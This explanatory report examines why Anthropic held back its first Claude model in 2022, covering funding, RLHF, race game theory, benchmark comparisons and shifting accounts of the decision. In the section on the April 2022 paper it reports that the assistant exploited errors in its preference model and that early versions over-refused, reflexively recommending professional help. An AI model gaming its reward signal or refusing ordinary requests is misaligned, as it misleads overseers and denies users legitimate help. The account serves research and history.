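# Anthropic's 2022 decision not to release its first Claude model

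## Anthropic and the chatbot field in 2022

In 2022 Anthropic, an AI company in San Francisco, trained the first Claude model, a chat assistant that could answer questions and carry out written instructions. Its leaders chose not to release it to the public that year. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that he wanted to avoid setting off a race between AI companies. The TIME journalist Perrigo found in *Inside Anthropic* that many people who work on AI safety took the decision as a sign that the company would put safety ahead of money. OpenAI, a rival in the same city, launched its own assistant, ChatGPT, on 30 November 2022, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023.

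The decision carries that meaning only if Anthropic had a model it could release, held it back for the reason its leaders give, and lost something by waiting. How much good the waiting did depends on whether it slowed anyone down. All of this is hard to judge without knowing how small the company was in 2022 and how little of the technology outsiders had seen.

### The founders and their money

Anthropic's seven founders all came from OpenAI. Dario Amodei had joined in 2016 and risen to vice president for research. His sister Daniela, now Anthropic's president, had been vice president of safety and policy. The others were Jared Kaplan, a physicist; Chris Olah, who studies what happens inside AI models; Tom Brown, one of OpenAI's first 20 employees; Sam McCandlish; and Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director. According to The New Indian Express' *Five things to know about Anthropic*, the group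 left in December 2020 and launched the new company four weeks later. Anthropic also dates its founding to the beginning of 2021, though some press reports, including SiliconANGLE's *AI research company Anthropic raises $580M in funding* (2022), give 2020.

Explaining why he left OpenAI, Amodei recalled in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* that around 2019 he and his future co-founders became convinced that AI systems get better at all kinds of mental tasks when given more computing power and data. If that was right, the technology would matter enormously and its builders had to take great care, and the group did not think OpenAI's leadership took this seriously. In the interview behind The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO talks about being labeled a doomer*, he attributed the break to lost trust. He had led the project that built GPT-3, OpenAI's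 large language model of 2020, but the people above him decided on governance, safety studies and how to release models. He gave much the same answer in June 2026, when he saw no point in arguing with people whose vision he did not share and whom he did not trust, according to Business Today's *Why argue with someone when you don't have* (2026). Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*, adds the complaint that OpenAI was putting too much weight on products.

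These accounts come from one side, and OpenAI declined to comment for Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity*. The complaint about releases is the relevant one for 2022, because after leaving OpenAI the founders could make such decisions themselves.

Anthropic had plenty of money in 2022. It raised $124 million in May 2021, in a round led by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, and another $580 million on 29 April 2022, in a round led by Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. FTX put in $500 million, about 70% of everything Anthropic had raised by then, but its shares carried no votes, so Bankman-Fried had no formal say over what the company released. Several of the early backers had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and took catastrophic risk from AI seriously before most people did. These investors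 were probably less impatient for a product than an ordinary venture fund, though that is a guess based on their interests.

Anthropic had around 40 staff in April 2022 and, according to Perrigo, roughly 50 by the summer. It had nothing for sale. "We didn't have any idea about how we would make money," Amodei told Kahn of the early days. Anthropic was a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets directors weigh a stated mission against investors' returns. Amodei argues that this leaves the company freer to give up profit when safety requires it.

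### Language models, RLHF and the frontier

A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. It writes by repeatedly adding its own prediction to the text and predicting again. It acquires its abilities in training, without its makers programming them one by one, and it gains more of them as it gets bigger. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes how several of the company's future founders made this precise in 2019 with "scaling laws", which relate a model's performance to its size and to the amount of data and computation its makers use. The same team then led the training of GPT-3, which has more than 173 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. The method was not secret, and Amodei told Perrigo that "anyone can build it if they have enough money."

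A raw language model makes a poor assistant. It may follow a question with more questions, since lists of questions are common in its training text. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) corrects this. The model writes several answers to the same request, and paid workers mark the ones they prefer. A second model learns from those marks to predict which answers people will like. The developer then trains the first model further, rewarding it for answers that the second one scores highly. If the workers prefer polite refusals over answers that give dangerous instructions, the model learns to refuse.

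RLHF is therefore both a safety technique and a way to make a product. Anthropic spent its first year or so training models with it to be "helpful and harmless", and published a dataset so that other labs could do the same. In its 2023 post, Anthropic acknowledged that people in AI safety disagree about whether RLHF "really" was safety research, and said that it was. The first Claude came out of this safety work, so Anthropic did not have to abandon its research agenda to build a chatbot that people might pay for.

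The frontier is the set of most capable models at a given time, public or not. The public state of the art is the set of most capable models that outsiders can use. A wide gap between them means that some developer knows things about AI that its rivals, customers and regulators do not. Anthropic argues that it must work at the frontier because some dangers may appear only in very capable systems and some safety methods work only on large models. It also acknowledges that such safety research could speed up the arrival of dangerous technology. This effect is usually called acceleration, a term that covers anything a developer does that makes AI progress or investment come sooner.

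### What outsiders could use, and what companies kept inside

In mid-2022 the best publicly available language models were GPT-3 and its descendants. OpenAI sold access to them mainly as a service for developers, whose programs sent in text and received a continuation. Anyone with an account could also type into a test page on OpenAI's website. In January 2022 the service's default had become InstructGPT, a set of GPT-3 models that OpenAI had trained with human feedback. Anthropic was therefore not the only company that knew how to train a raw model to follow instructions. These models took one request at a time, and few people outside software and research had tried them.

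Some companies had better chatbots in-house than the public could use. Google had shown LaMDA, a language model built for dialogue, in May 2021 but kept it for its own staff. Most people who knew of LaMDA had heard of it through Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who said in June 2022 that he believed it was sentient, a claim Google rejected. That August, Google began letting small groups of outsiders try narrow demonstrations of it. DeepMind, Google's sister lab, described its own assistant, Sparrow, in September but did not release it. Anthropic later used some of DeepMind's rules for Sparrow to train Claude. Meta put a chatbot, BlenderBot 3, on the open web in August, but it was weak and made little lasting impression.

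Anthropic was therefore one of several companies with an unreleased assistant. NDTV's *Claude 1 Existed Before ChatGPT* quotes Amodei telling a podcast in February 2026 that "a couple of other companies could see the power of the models." Companies can hold back an assistant for many reasons, so the lack of a release is weak evidence of motive. A company that depends on a search engine, for example, has an obvious reason, because users would blame it for the assistant's false answers.

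Some of Anthropic's founders had already been through a more public case of withholding a model, at OpenAI. In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, the forerunner of GPT-3, but published only a small version, saying that people might misuse the model to mass-produce false or abusive text. It released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, by which time it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Amodei led the research team that built GPT-2, but the policy team under Clark decided to withhold it, and Clark argued for the decision in public. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a blog essay, now states that the decision was not Amodei's, though its author had earlier credited him with it.

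Unlike Anthropic in 2022, OpenAI advertised what GPT-2 could do while withholding the model. Such publicity can warn society, but it can also alarm competitors. A lab that fears a race therefore has reason to keep quiet about its model as well as withhold it. Anthropic has written that it generally does not publish research aimed at making models more capable, and that it tries to be careful about demonstrating frontier abilities.

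### The race worry as a prisoner's dilemma

In an AI race, developers release or scale up models faster than they otherwise would because they fear that rivals will do so first. The prisoner's dilemma, a well-known model from game theory, describes this kind of trap. Two prisoners each choose whether to betray the other or stay silent. Each gets a lighter sentence by betraying, whatever the other does, so both betray and serve longer than if both had stayed silent.

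In this example, two AI labs take the place of the prisoners. Each has a chat assistant and can release it or wait. The numbers below are invented, and a higher number is better for that lab. They represent everything the lab's leaders care about, including customers, investment, and time for safety work before competition sets in. Only the order of the numbers matters.

| | Lab B waits | Lab B releases |
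|---|---|---|
| **Lab A waits** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **Lab A releases** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B waits, A gets 3 by waiting and 4 by releasing, because releasing gives it the market to itself. If B releases, A gets 1 by waiting and 2 by releasing. A therefore does better by releasing whatever B does. B reasons the same way, so both release and get 2 each, although each would have gotten 3 if both had waited. A promise to wait does not help unless something enforces it, since each lab gains by breaking it.

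Amodei compared the 2022 decision to a prisoner's dilemma when he spoke to Perrigo. He complained that the market rewards companies for taking risks and punishes the responsible ones, and said, "I want to change the ecosystem so there is no prisoner's dilemma."

Taken literally, though, the comparison does not fit well with what Anthropic did. In the table above, a lab that waits loses a point whatever its rival does, and its waiting gives the rival no reason to wait. Holding back would hurt the lab and achieve little, unless the rival had no assistant ready or had not yet noticed how valuable one was.

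Swapping the 3s and the 4s makes waiting together the best result and releasing alone the second best. A now prefers to wait if B waits, but still prefers to release if B releases. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Each lab does whatever it expects the other to do, so one release is enough to start everyone releasing. Amodei's stated fear that Claude would kick off a race fits this game better than the first. But in this game, a lab that expects its rival to wait gives up no advantage by waiting too. It is betting that the rival will wait, which is less impressive than giving up an advantage, but possibly wiser.

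Both games also leave out time. A lab can wait, watch, and release after another lab does, as Anthropic ended up doing. It then gives up a head start, and how much that matters depends on how loyal early users turn out to be.

### From spring 2022 to March 2023

Accounts differ somewhat on how long Anthropic held Claude back. Anthropic says it trained the first version in spring 2022. Perrigo writes that the company finished it that summer, about three months before ChatGPT's release. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the delay was roughly six months. Counting back from Claude's release in March 2023 gives September 2022, which fits Perrigo's account. Counting from spring 2022 gives a delay of nine months to a year. The earlier date probably refers to a first trained model and the later one to something closer to a finished assistant.

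The end of the delay is not clear-cut either. In March 2023, Anthropic released Claude to customers and users it had approved. Financial Express' *From AI safety startup to Wall Street* names Notion, Quora and DuckDuckGo among the early partners. The general public got access only with Claude 2, on 11 July 2023, according to Vox.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Spring 2022 | Anthropic trains the first version of Claude |
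| 29 April 2022 | Anthropic announces its $580 million funding round, with Bankman-Fried as lead investor |
| Summer 2022 | Amodei decides against a release; safety testing continues inside the company |
| November 2022 | FTX, Anthropic's largest investor, collapses |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT |
| 8 March 2023 | Anthropic states publicly that it put safety research ahead of deploying Claude in 2022, and that it has now begun to deploy it |
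| March 2023 | Anthropic releases Claude to approved customers and users |

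## What the first Claude was and whether it was ready to release

Anthropic trained the first Claude around April 2022, when it published a long paper on how to build a chat assistant. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes a series of assistants that the company had trained and tested with paid users. Six of Anthropic's seven founders co-wrote the paper, as did Ben Mann, another former OpenAI employee, whom some accounts also count as a co-founder.

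The main text of the paper never mentions Claude. Anthropic's later account of the 2022 model and the founders' recollections don't equate it with any model in the paper. The link between them is an inference from the dates, the method and the people involved. The paper is still the best guide to what the company could build that spring. It is also fairly candid, because its authors were writing for other researchers and had no product to sell.

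### The assistant in the April 2022 paper

Bai and colleagues trained models in seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. The largest was less than a third the size of GPT-3. To get a first rough assistant, they took example conversations in which an assistant behaves well, and trained the model to answer as if those examples always came before the user's question. This made it good enough for people to talk to, and RLHF could begin.

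The people were crowdworkers, who do small paid jobs online. Most came through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and the rest through the freelancing site Upwork. A worker typed a request for help with any task that involved only text, and the model wrote two replies. The worker picked the more helpful and honest one, and the conversation continued from there. In separate sessions, called red teaming, workers tried to provoke the model into doing harm, for instance by asking for help with a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful reply. Anthropic gathered about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 from red teaming.

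Anthropic mostly left the workers to decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. It judged them by how well they wrote, on the theory that people who hold interesting conversations also judge replies well. At one stage about 20 workers had produced roughly 80% of the data, so the assistant's behavior came largely from a small group. When Anthropic's researchers compared their own choices with the workers', they agreed only about 63% of the time, against 50% by chance.

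The second model in RLHF, called the preference model, gives every reply a score. If replies A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))).

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point about 73%, and a lead of two points about 88%. When the researchers trained the assistant on these scores, they subtracted a very small penalty for drifting from its starting model.

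With this method, the assistant can earn a high score without pleasing anyone. To measure the problem, Bai and colleagues split their data in half and trained a separate preference model on each half. They trained the assistant against one model and checked it with the other. The two scores stayed close until about 150,000 training samples, after which the model used for training gave higher scores. By then the assistant was partly exploiting mistakes in the preference model it was trained against.

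To address this, Anthropic gave the workers newly trained assistants about once a week for roughly five weeks, collected their choices between the new replies, and used them to retrain both the preference model and the assistant. Workers clearly preferred the retrained assistants. In a controlled comparison with equal amounts of data, they also preferred an assistant trained partly on these newer conversations to one trained only on the early ones.

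By April 2022 Anthropic already had a chat interface, whose design Mann had led, and people outside the company were using it to talk to new versions of the assistant every week.

### How good the assistant was

Anthropic hired professional writers to compose conversations in which an assistant gives excellent answers. Crowdworkers then compared the writers' last replies with the model's, and preferred the model's about 56% of the time. For each request, the model wrote 17 replies, and the researchers used the one the preference model ranked in the middle rather than the best one.

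Bai and colleagues warn against concluding from this that the assistant was as good as a professional. Many of the requests were easy, and the researchers, some of whom had spent hundreds of hours with the models, thought they could write harder questions on which people would beat the models more often. They expected their assistant to fall well short of a skilled human answering by chat, even one without internet access. The result does show that ordinary users liked the replies, which is a large part of what a consumer product needs.

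The safety training did not harm the model's other abilities. After RLHF, the 13-billion and 52-billion-parameter models did better on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning when given no worked examples, and as well as before when given some. Smaller models got worse. RLHF on ordinary conversation also modestly improved large models that the team had already trained to write Python code, but giving a coding model a good prompt without RLHF worked slightly better.

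The main drawback of harmlessness training was that workers judging only helpfulness preferred a version trained only to be helpful. Some early versions also tiresomely recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues traced this to their data, in which red-teaming workers had picked the worse of two replies. The model had therefore learned what to avoid but had seen few examples of a good answer to a bad request, and it could easily score well by refusing outright. Adding more helpfulness requests to the training partly fixed the problem.

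Other faults were still there in the final version:

- Asked whether five is greater than seven, the assistant answered yes. When a researcher objected, it produced a muddled argument that ended by calling five the smaller number.
- Workers often preferred replies that contained web addresses that did not work, so the training did little to discourage made-up links.
- The assistant became more likely to write offensive or explicit text when a user asked it to imitate a style.
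- On a test of whether models repeat popular falsehoods, RLHF closed a bit less than half of the gap that the researchers hoped a truly helpful model would close.

Bai and colleagues also acknowledged that they had worked on the model's average behavior and had not tried to rule out its worst behavior. That is a sensible place for a research project to start, but it is a serious gap in a public release, because a million users will quickly run into the worst cases. They called their work "step one" and wrote that how and when to deploy such systems was a harder question than how to train them.

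Anthropic was still working on harmlessness at the end of the year. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), published in December, its researchers again used language models pretrained as the April paper describes. They started with assistants trained only to be helpful and looked for a way to make them harmless with far less human labeling. As Mann explained in a podcast interview, *Anthropic’s Benjamin Mann* (2025), the model writes a reply, checks it against a written principle, and rewrites it if it falls short. Anthropic then trains the model to give the improved reply straight away. A Claude released in the summer of 2022 would probably have lacked at least some of this work, and would have been a cruder product than the one customers got in March 2023.

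### How it compared with rival models

Anthropic's own tests could not show how its model ranked against other companies' models, because developers in 2022 chose their own benchmarks and often chose different ones. For example, *Language Models are Changing AI* (2022), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, reports that the original papers for Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter model and Google's T5 had no test datasets in common.

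The Stanford group published that complaint on 17 November 2022, along with HELM, an evaluation meant to address it. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) defined 16 core scenarios, or kinds of task, and seven things to measure: accuracy, calibration, robustness (whether a model still answers correctly after small changes to the input), fairness (whether it does equally well for different groups of speakers), bias, toxicity and efficiency. The group tested 30 models from 12 organizations, all with the same prompts. Anthropic's model was closed to the public, so collaborators ran it for the evaluation.

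*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* ranked the models by how often each one beat the others in head-to-head comparisons. The table shows the top of the ranking, taken from an outside reader's notes on the paper.

| Model | Developer | Parameters | Place in the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT davinci v2 | OpenAI | 175 billion | First for accuracy, robustness and fairness |
| TNLG v2 | Microsoft and Nvidia | 530 billion | Second for accuracy and fairness |
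| Anthropic-LM v4-s3 | Anthropic | 52 billion | In the top three for accuracy, robustness and fairness |

Anthropic's model did about as well as a system ten times its size, which is strong evidence that it was competitive. Its smaller size would also have made it cheaper to run, other things being equal, which would have helped if the company had wanted to sell access.

On these tasks, at least, the same ranking puts Anthropic's model slightly behind the top model, which OpenAI was already selling access to. This counts against the more flattering account that Anthropic held back a model far more capable than anything the public had.

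The HELM result is limited evidence about Claude. Stanford tested a model called Anthropic-LM, which was the same size as the largest model in the April paper but was not necessarily the assistant people were chatting with. Anthropic may also have had a stronger model that it did not submit. Scores on written tasks are a poor measure of how well a model handles conversation. An assistant that remembers what the user said three messages ago and takes correction politely can be much more useful than a model with slightly better test scores. Anthropic had trained its assistant on whole conversations, while InstructGPT took one request at a time, and the ranking would not reflect that advantage.

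HELM also found that Anthropic's model was among the three that most often reproduced existing text word for word, a fault a company would have to consider before a release. The other two were from OpenAI, which had put them on sale anyway. All three were among the more accurate models, so this was a common problem with strong models of the period.

### The Slack version

Anthropic let some outsiders use Claude in 2022, including friends and family of the company. In a 2025 interview, transcribed in InfoCaptor's *Anthropic Co-founder*, Tom Brown recalled that the company had a version of "Claude one" in Slack, the workplace messaging service, maybe nine months before ChatGPT. An interviewer from the startup investor Y Combinator remembered having it in that firm's Slack.

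A Slack bot is an account controlled by a program. Users message it as they would a colleague, and the program passes each message to the model and posts the reply in the chat. This suits a small company because Slack already provides the accounts, chat window and message history, so the developer only has to supply the answers. The number of users also stays small, since someone has to add the bot to each workspace.

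Nine months before ChatGPT would be about the start of March 2022, earlier than the spring and summer dates in other accounts. Brown was speaking loosely, three years later, and in the same conversation the discussion of whether to launch is dated to summer 2022. If the early date is right, the Slack bot was in use at about the same time as the experiments in the April paper, and may have run on one of those models.

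The Slack version shows that people who did not work for Anthropic, and whom it was not paying to rate replies, could use Claude for whatever they liked months before ChatGPT existed. It is weaker evidence of the model's quality, because friends forgive mistakes and are much less likely than strangers to try hard to make a chatbot say something vile. Mann has described the model of that period as pretty basic and has said that Anthropic had not optimized it for speed.

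A basic model could still have found users. The public chatbots of mid-2022 were poor, and ChatGPT itself made up facts and failed at simple arithmetic when it came out. Anthropic's assistant did not have to be reliable to be worth releasing commercially. A responsible release would have required it to be more reliable, and the April paper gives reasons to doubt that it was reliable enough.

### Serving it to many people

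Running a model for the public is a different engineering problem from running it for a few hundred people. Each reply occupies expensive chips for as long as the model is writing. At two bytes per parameter, a common format, a 52-billion-parameter model takes up 104 gigabytes of memory, and the largest version of Nvidia's leading AI chip in mid-2022 had 80. A single copy would therefore have needed at least two chips. A popular service needs many copies, along with software that distributes requests among them and keeps working when a machine fails.

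Brown is the most useful source here because computing infrastructure was his job. He said his two main projects in Anthropic's first year were building the systems to train a model and getting the computing power to train it. Neither involved serving the model to the public. Looking back at 2022, he said Anthropic would not have had the infrastructure to serve Claude if it had tried to launch it as a product.

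According to Brown, Anthropic was unsure whether launching Claude would be good for the world, so it "hesitated for too long" over building the serving systems. On his account, the missing infrastructure was a result of this indecision, not the reason Anthropic held Claude back. He presents the hesitation as a mistake he learned from, and he noticed the importance of the infrastructure only in hindsight.

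This is one founder's memory, and it is convenient for Anthropic, since a company looks better if doubts about the public good delayed its release than if it was unprepared. But the account also includes an unflattering admission, which makes it more believable, and it fits what is known about the company's resources. After its April funding round, Anthropic could have paid for a good deal of computing power. It was shorter on engineers' time, and any engineers serving customers would not have been doing research.

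For part of the project described in the April paper, Anthropic improved the model's replies by having it write several, most often 16, and showing workers only those the preference model scored highest. The workers complained that this version was slower, and Anthropic raised their pay to compensate. Paying customers would have been less willing to wait. RLHF largely removes this delay, because the finished model has learned to write the better reply on its first attempt.

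### A product around the model

Anthropic had done little of the work needed to turn its model into a product, such as deciding who it was for, what it would cost, how people would sign up, and what would happen when they misused it. Brown said the founders began without knowing whether they would make a product or what it would look like. Mann recalled in his podcast interview that he started the product team "from scratch" and had to persuade the whole company that it needed a product and should not be only a research organization. He gave no date, but his account shows how weak the commercial side was at the start.

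The lack of a polished product would have been a smaller obstacle than the lack of serving capacity, because Anthropic could have sold access to developers, as OpenAI did, and left the products to them. It later did so through an API, which lets other companies' software send requests to the model. Brown said that before Claude Code, its coding tool, Anthropic had bet entirely on the API because it thought outside startups would find better uses for Claude than it could. ChatGPT was also little more than a text box on a web page when OpenAI launched it.

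Getting from the Slack bot to a modest release might have taken roughly three months. Anthropic was deploying Claude a little over three months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, so if it had started the same work in July 2022, it could perhaps have had approved customers by October. This estimate may be too optimistic, because Anthropic may have begun preparing before ChatGPT appeared, and because a rival's success makes a company hurry. Opening Claude to everyone took much longer, until July 2023.

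In the summer of 2022, Anthropic could have managed a limited release of its model, but not a launch on the scale of ChatGPT. It had a decent assistant, a small group of contented users, and enough money to start selling access to developers within a few months. But it had no service that could take in a million people in a week, as ChatGPT did, and it would have needed to start building one well before the summer to have it ready by November.

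## The decision and the reasons given for it

The known explanations of why Anthropic held Claude back all come from the company's own leaders and date from after ChatGPT's launch. Amodei called the decision "well documented" in February 2026 on a podcast hosted by the Indian entrepreneur Nikhil Kamath (transcribed in The Singju Post's *People by WTF*, 2026). The documentation consists mostly of statements by Amodei and his colleagues, and of articles by journalists who interviewed them. The table compares five accounts.

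| Date | Speaker | When the model existed | Reason for holding back | Claimed effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | The company, in a post by Anthropic | Trained in spring 2022 | Chose to use it for safety research ahead of public deployment | None |
| 2024 | Amodei, to Perrigo | Finished training in summer 2022 | Wanted to avoid a race and to continue safety testing | None; Perrigo notes that a race began anyway |
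| July 2025 | Mann, in *Anthropic’s Benjamin Mann* | No date given | Anthropic saw itself as a research company and needed persuading to have a product | None |
| August 2025 | Brown, in InfoCaptor | In Slack perhaps nine months before ChatGPT | Unsure that a launch would be good for the world | None |
| February 2026 | Amodei, in The Singju Post | An "early version" before ChatGPT | Feared an arms race that would leave too little time to build AI safely | The world "probably gained a few months" |

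Mann was describing his work on the product team and did not mention the 2022 decision, but his remark shows what the company thought about products in its early years.

### How the stated reason changed

Anthropic first explained the decision briefly in March 2023. It wrote that it had put safety research with Claude ahead of public deployment, and that it had begun to deploy the model now that Claude was less far ahead of the public state of the art. Anthropic did not mention rivals there. The passage appears in a description of its capabilities research, meaning work that makes AI better at tasks in general, just after the company explained that it mostly keeps such work unpublished because it does not want to speed up progress. Elsewhere in the post, Anthropic warned that rapid progress could set off competitive races in which companies or countries might deploy untrustworthy systems.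 Together, these passages come close to the race explanation, but Anthropic did not state it outright.

Safety research is also an odd reason for not releasing a model, because a company can study a model and sell it at the same time. The two compete only for staff and computing power. They did compete at Anthropic, which had about 50 people, so the statement may just describe how the company spent its time.

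By 2024 the main reason given had become the wish to avoid triggering a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems, as Perrigo described it. He also wrote that Amodei worried about the consequences of releasing the model and chose to continue testing it. Most of this is Perrigo's paraphrase. The quoted words are mainly about whether the decision was right, with little about why Amodei made it. He suspects that he did the right thing but finds it "not totally clear-cut".

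Amodei gave his clearest explanation to Kamath. He said that a release might have started an arms race and left Anthropic too little time to build AI systems safely. On this account, the danger came from what a hurried industry would build next, and Claude itself could have been harmless. He also called the situation a "one-time overhang". In AI, an overhang is an ability that exists but that nobody has yet used. He probably meant that several companies knew how powerful the models were and the public did not, because he went on to say that a couple of other companies could see it too. NDTV took him to mean that Anthropic had a temporary edge. The first company to release a good assistant would show the public how powerful the models were, and the others would then have little to gain by waiting.

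Brown's reason is vaguer, because a launch might be bad for the world by starting a race, by letting people misuse the product, or both. Summify's *Anthropic Co-founder*, an online summary of his interview, lists uncertainty about social effects and underdeveloped serving systems as two reasons for the delay. But in InfoCaptor's transcript, which is better evidence than the summary, Brown said Anthropic had not built the systems because of that uncertainty.

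InfoCaptor, in another summary, writes that Anthropic hesitated over products until ChatGPT's success showed their potential. This explanation would be less flattering, because a company that doesn't expect a chatbot to sell believes it gives up little by not releasing it. Perrigo, however, writes that Amodei knew a release could bring fame and fortune. Still, someone can be certain that a model is powerful and badly underestimate how many people will want to talk to it.

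Over three years, the company's explanation shifted from research priorities to avoiding a race, and then to avoiding an arms race. Hindsight may account for some of this, since once ChatGPT had started a race, it was natural to describe the wait as avoiding one. Amodei also had a reason to present the decision favorably. Kamath had just suggested to him that people distrust anyone who claims to be doing good, and Amodei replied that they should judge Anthropic by its actions, starting with the 2022 decision. He conceded that a skeptic could explain away any one of those actions. But he did not invent the worry about a race for Kamath, because its main parts were already in the March 2023 post.

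### Why the date matters

The accounts also disagree about when Anthropic first had a Claude model to withhold, with dates from early spring to late summer of 2022. Thompson (2023), an outside compiler of AI milestones, dates the end of training for the first internal version to August 2022 in *Timeline from OpenAI to Anthropic to Claude-Next*. He published the timeline in the month of Claude's release, long before the later interviews, and it matches Perrigo's account.

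The date matters because a longer delay needs more explanation. If Anthropic had a usable assistant at the end of April, it withheld the assistant from the public for seven months before ChatGPT appeared. If it finished the assistant in late August, the wait was only three months, and a careful company might spend that long testing a new model anyway. OpenAI has said that it finished training GPT-4 in August 2022. It spent more than six months on testing and further training before releasing the model in March 2023, and few people regard that delay as a sacrifice.

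Perrigo's later date makes the decision look more dramatic, but it also makes the delay easier to explain without any special motive. If Anthropic's own date, in spring, is right, something other than routine testing must account for more of the delay.

### Race, danger and readiness

A company may hold back a model for three main reasons. It may expect the release to spur rivals to release or scale up their own models faster, which could do harm even if its own model never hurts anyone. It may think the model itself could do harm, for example by giving dangerous advice or helping someone commit a crime. Or the product may not be ready, perhaps because it is too unreliable or the company cannot serve enough users.

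Anthropic's leaders do not seem to have thought the first Claude very dangerous. In 2024, when the company was selling the much stronger Claude 3, Amodei told Perrigo it would not yet be credible for him to warn government officials of a "clear and present danger". In 2025, Mann said he did not think AI was "that dangerous right now". Smaller harms from the 2022 model, such as false answers and offensive text, were a real problem, and the safety testing that Perrigo mentions could have reduced them.

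Mann also described a product that Anthropic did hold back because of danger. The company had built a prototype of a consumer product in which Claude operates the user's computer. The team could not work out how to make it safe enough for people to trust, so the company released only a basic version for developers. The five accounts of 2022 are less specific, and none of them mentions a harm that Claude might have caused or a test that it failed.

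A company is unlikely to volunteer that it was unready, since wanting to prevent an arms race sounds better than lacking servers. Brown nevertheless admitted to the missing servers, and Mann to the missing product team, though their admissions do not prove that unreadiness was the motive. In the same interview, Mann said that Anthropic at first expected to have to choose between safety and keeping up with competitors, and only later found that work on one helped the other. People who expect such a choice tend to see product work as time taken from their mission and avoid it, so Anthropic may have been unready partly because of what its staff believed.

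Avoiding a race is the reason that reflects best on Anthropic, but a selfish company could have had it too. Google already had a chatbot in-house, along with far more money, staff and computing power. A startup of 50 people with no serving systems might well have preferred not to push Google into competing. Amodei may have feared a race because he thought it would be bad for the world, because he expected Anthropic to do badly in it, or both. He has given only the first reason. The second is a guess, and one reason to doubt it is that a small startup usually gains from being first, since a popular product brings in the investment it needs to compete.

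### What people wrote in 2022, and who decided

A document from 2022 would be better evidence than any of these recollections, because its writer would not have known the effect ChatGPT would have. No memo or board minutes about the decision are public. The closest public document is a research paper that Anthropic staff wrote when the company was about a year old. They warned that profit and prestige would push companies to deploy large models while still very unsure what the models could do, and they argued that the industry's incentives had to change.

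This is good evidence that Anthropic was worrying about competitive pressure before it had a product to hold back, but it does not show what the company decided about Claude. The warning also concerns both competition and danger, since it is about companies rushing out models they do not understand. Bai and colleagues' April paper left that question open too.

In the summer of 2022, Anthropic had no written rule for such decisions. Amodei and his colleagues relied on their own judgment, and nobody outside the company could check whether they kept to it. In a filmed conversation among the founders, published by Anthropic, Amodei recalled that in late 2022 he and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, first talked about limits on scaling. They considered a single cap, at which a developer would stop until researchers had solved certain safety problems, then replaced it with a series of thresholds,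 each with its own tests and precautions. This idea became the Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023.

Amodei and Christiano also thought that someone other than Anthropic should design the scheme, since rivals would be less likely to adopt rules from a competitor. Christiano then designed it. Amodei was evidently thinking hard in late 2022 about how Anthropic's actions would influence other companies, which fits well with the concern about a race.

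Some outsiders also wanted Anthropic to hold Claude back. An anonymous post on a forum for effective altruists was titled *Dear Anthropic people, please don't release Claude*, which suggests it was written before the release. The author later deleted most of it. One reader replied that people at Anthropic were probably already thinking about such things. Another wanted someone to write a more detailed version, because newcomers to AI safety tended to think well of Anthropic just for its ties to effective altruism.

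Perrigo presents the decision as Amodei's own, while Amodei and the company both say "we". Who else took part, and whether anyone objected, is not public. The founders had different views of business. In the filmed conversation, one recalled doubting that the world needed another AI lab and arguing for a long time for starting a nonprofit devoted to safety research. Mann argued in 2025 that Anthropic needs revenue to pay for safety research, and many users if governments are to listen to it. If the staff held similar views in 2022, Amodei could have found support for either releasing Claude or holding it back.

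No independent body had to approve his decision. Anthropic did not announce its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group with no financial stake in the company that elects part of its board, until 2023.

The delay may not have come from one decision. Perrigo describes a hard choice one summer, while Brown describes hesitation that went on too long. A company can put off a launch for months without anyone ruling it out, and its leaders may later remember this as a decision because the delay turned out to matter so much. Amodei's account is more definite than Brown's. As chief executive, he would know best whether he had made up his mind, but he also has more reason to remember it as a decision.

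### What the release date shows

The timing of Claude's release partly tests these accounts, because a company would wait for something different depending on its reason for holding back. Anthropic was deploying Claude to customers by 8 March 2023, 98 days after ChatGPT's launch.

| Reason | What would end the wait | What fits | What fits less well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | A rival releases a similar assistant | No public release before ChatGPT, and one soon after | Anthropic let outsiders use Claude in Slack in 2022 |
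| Danger | Anthropic makes the model safe enough | New work on harmlessness in December 2022; approved customers first | The release came so soon after a rival's |
| Readiness | Anthropic finishes the product and the systems to serve it | A wait of about three months after ChatGPT; public access only in July 2023 | Little product work in 2022, despite $580 million in new funding |

The race reason best fits the order of events. If Anthropic had been waiting only for its safety work, and that work was equally likely to finish on any day in the two years after August 2022, the chance of it finishing within the 98 days after ChatGPT's launch would have been about 13%. The two-year period is arbitrary, and a shorter one would make the coincidence less surprising, but some link between the two launches is very likely.

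ChatGPT would have given Anthropic a reason to release Claude even if something other than fear of starting a race had held it back. If Amodei had worried about misuse, he could now argue that Claude would add little harm, because anyone who wanted to misuse a chatbot already had one. If the product was unfinished, ChatGPT showed that finishing it would be worth a lot of money. The 98-day gap is best explained by Claude not being ready, since a company that had a finished service and was only waiting for a rival to go first could have released it within days.

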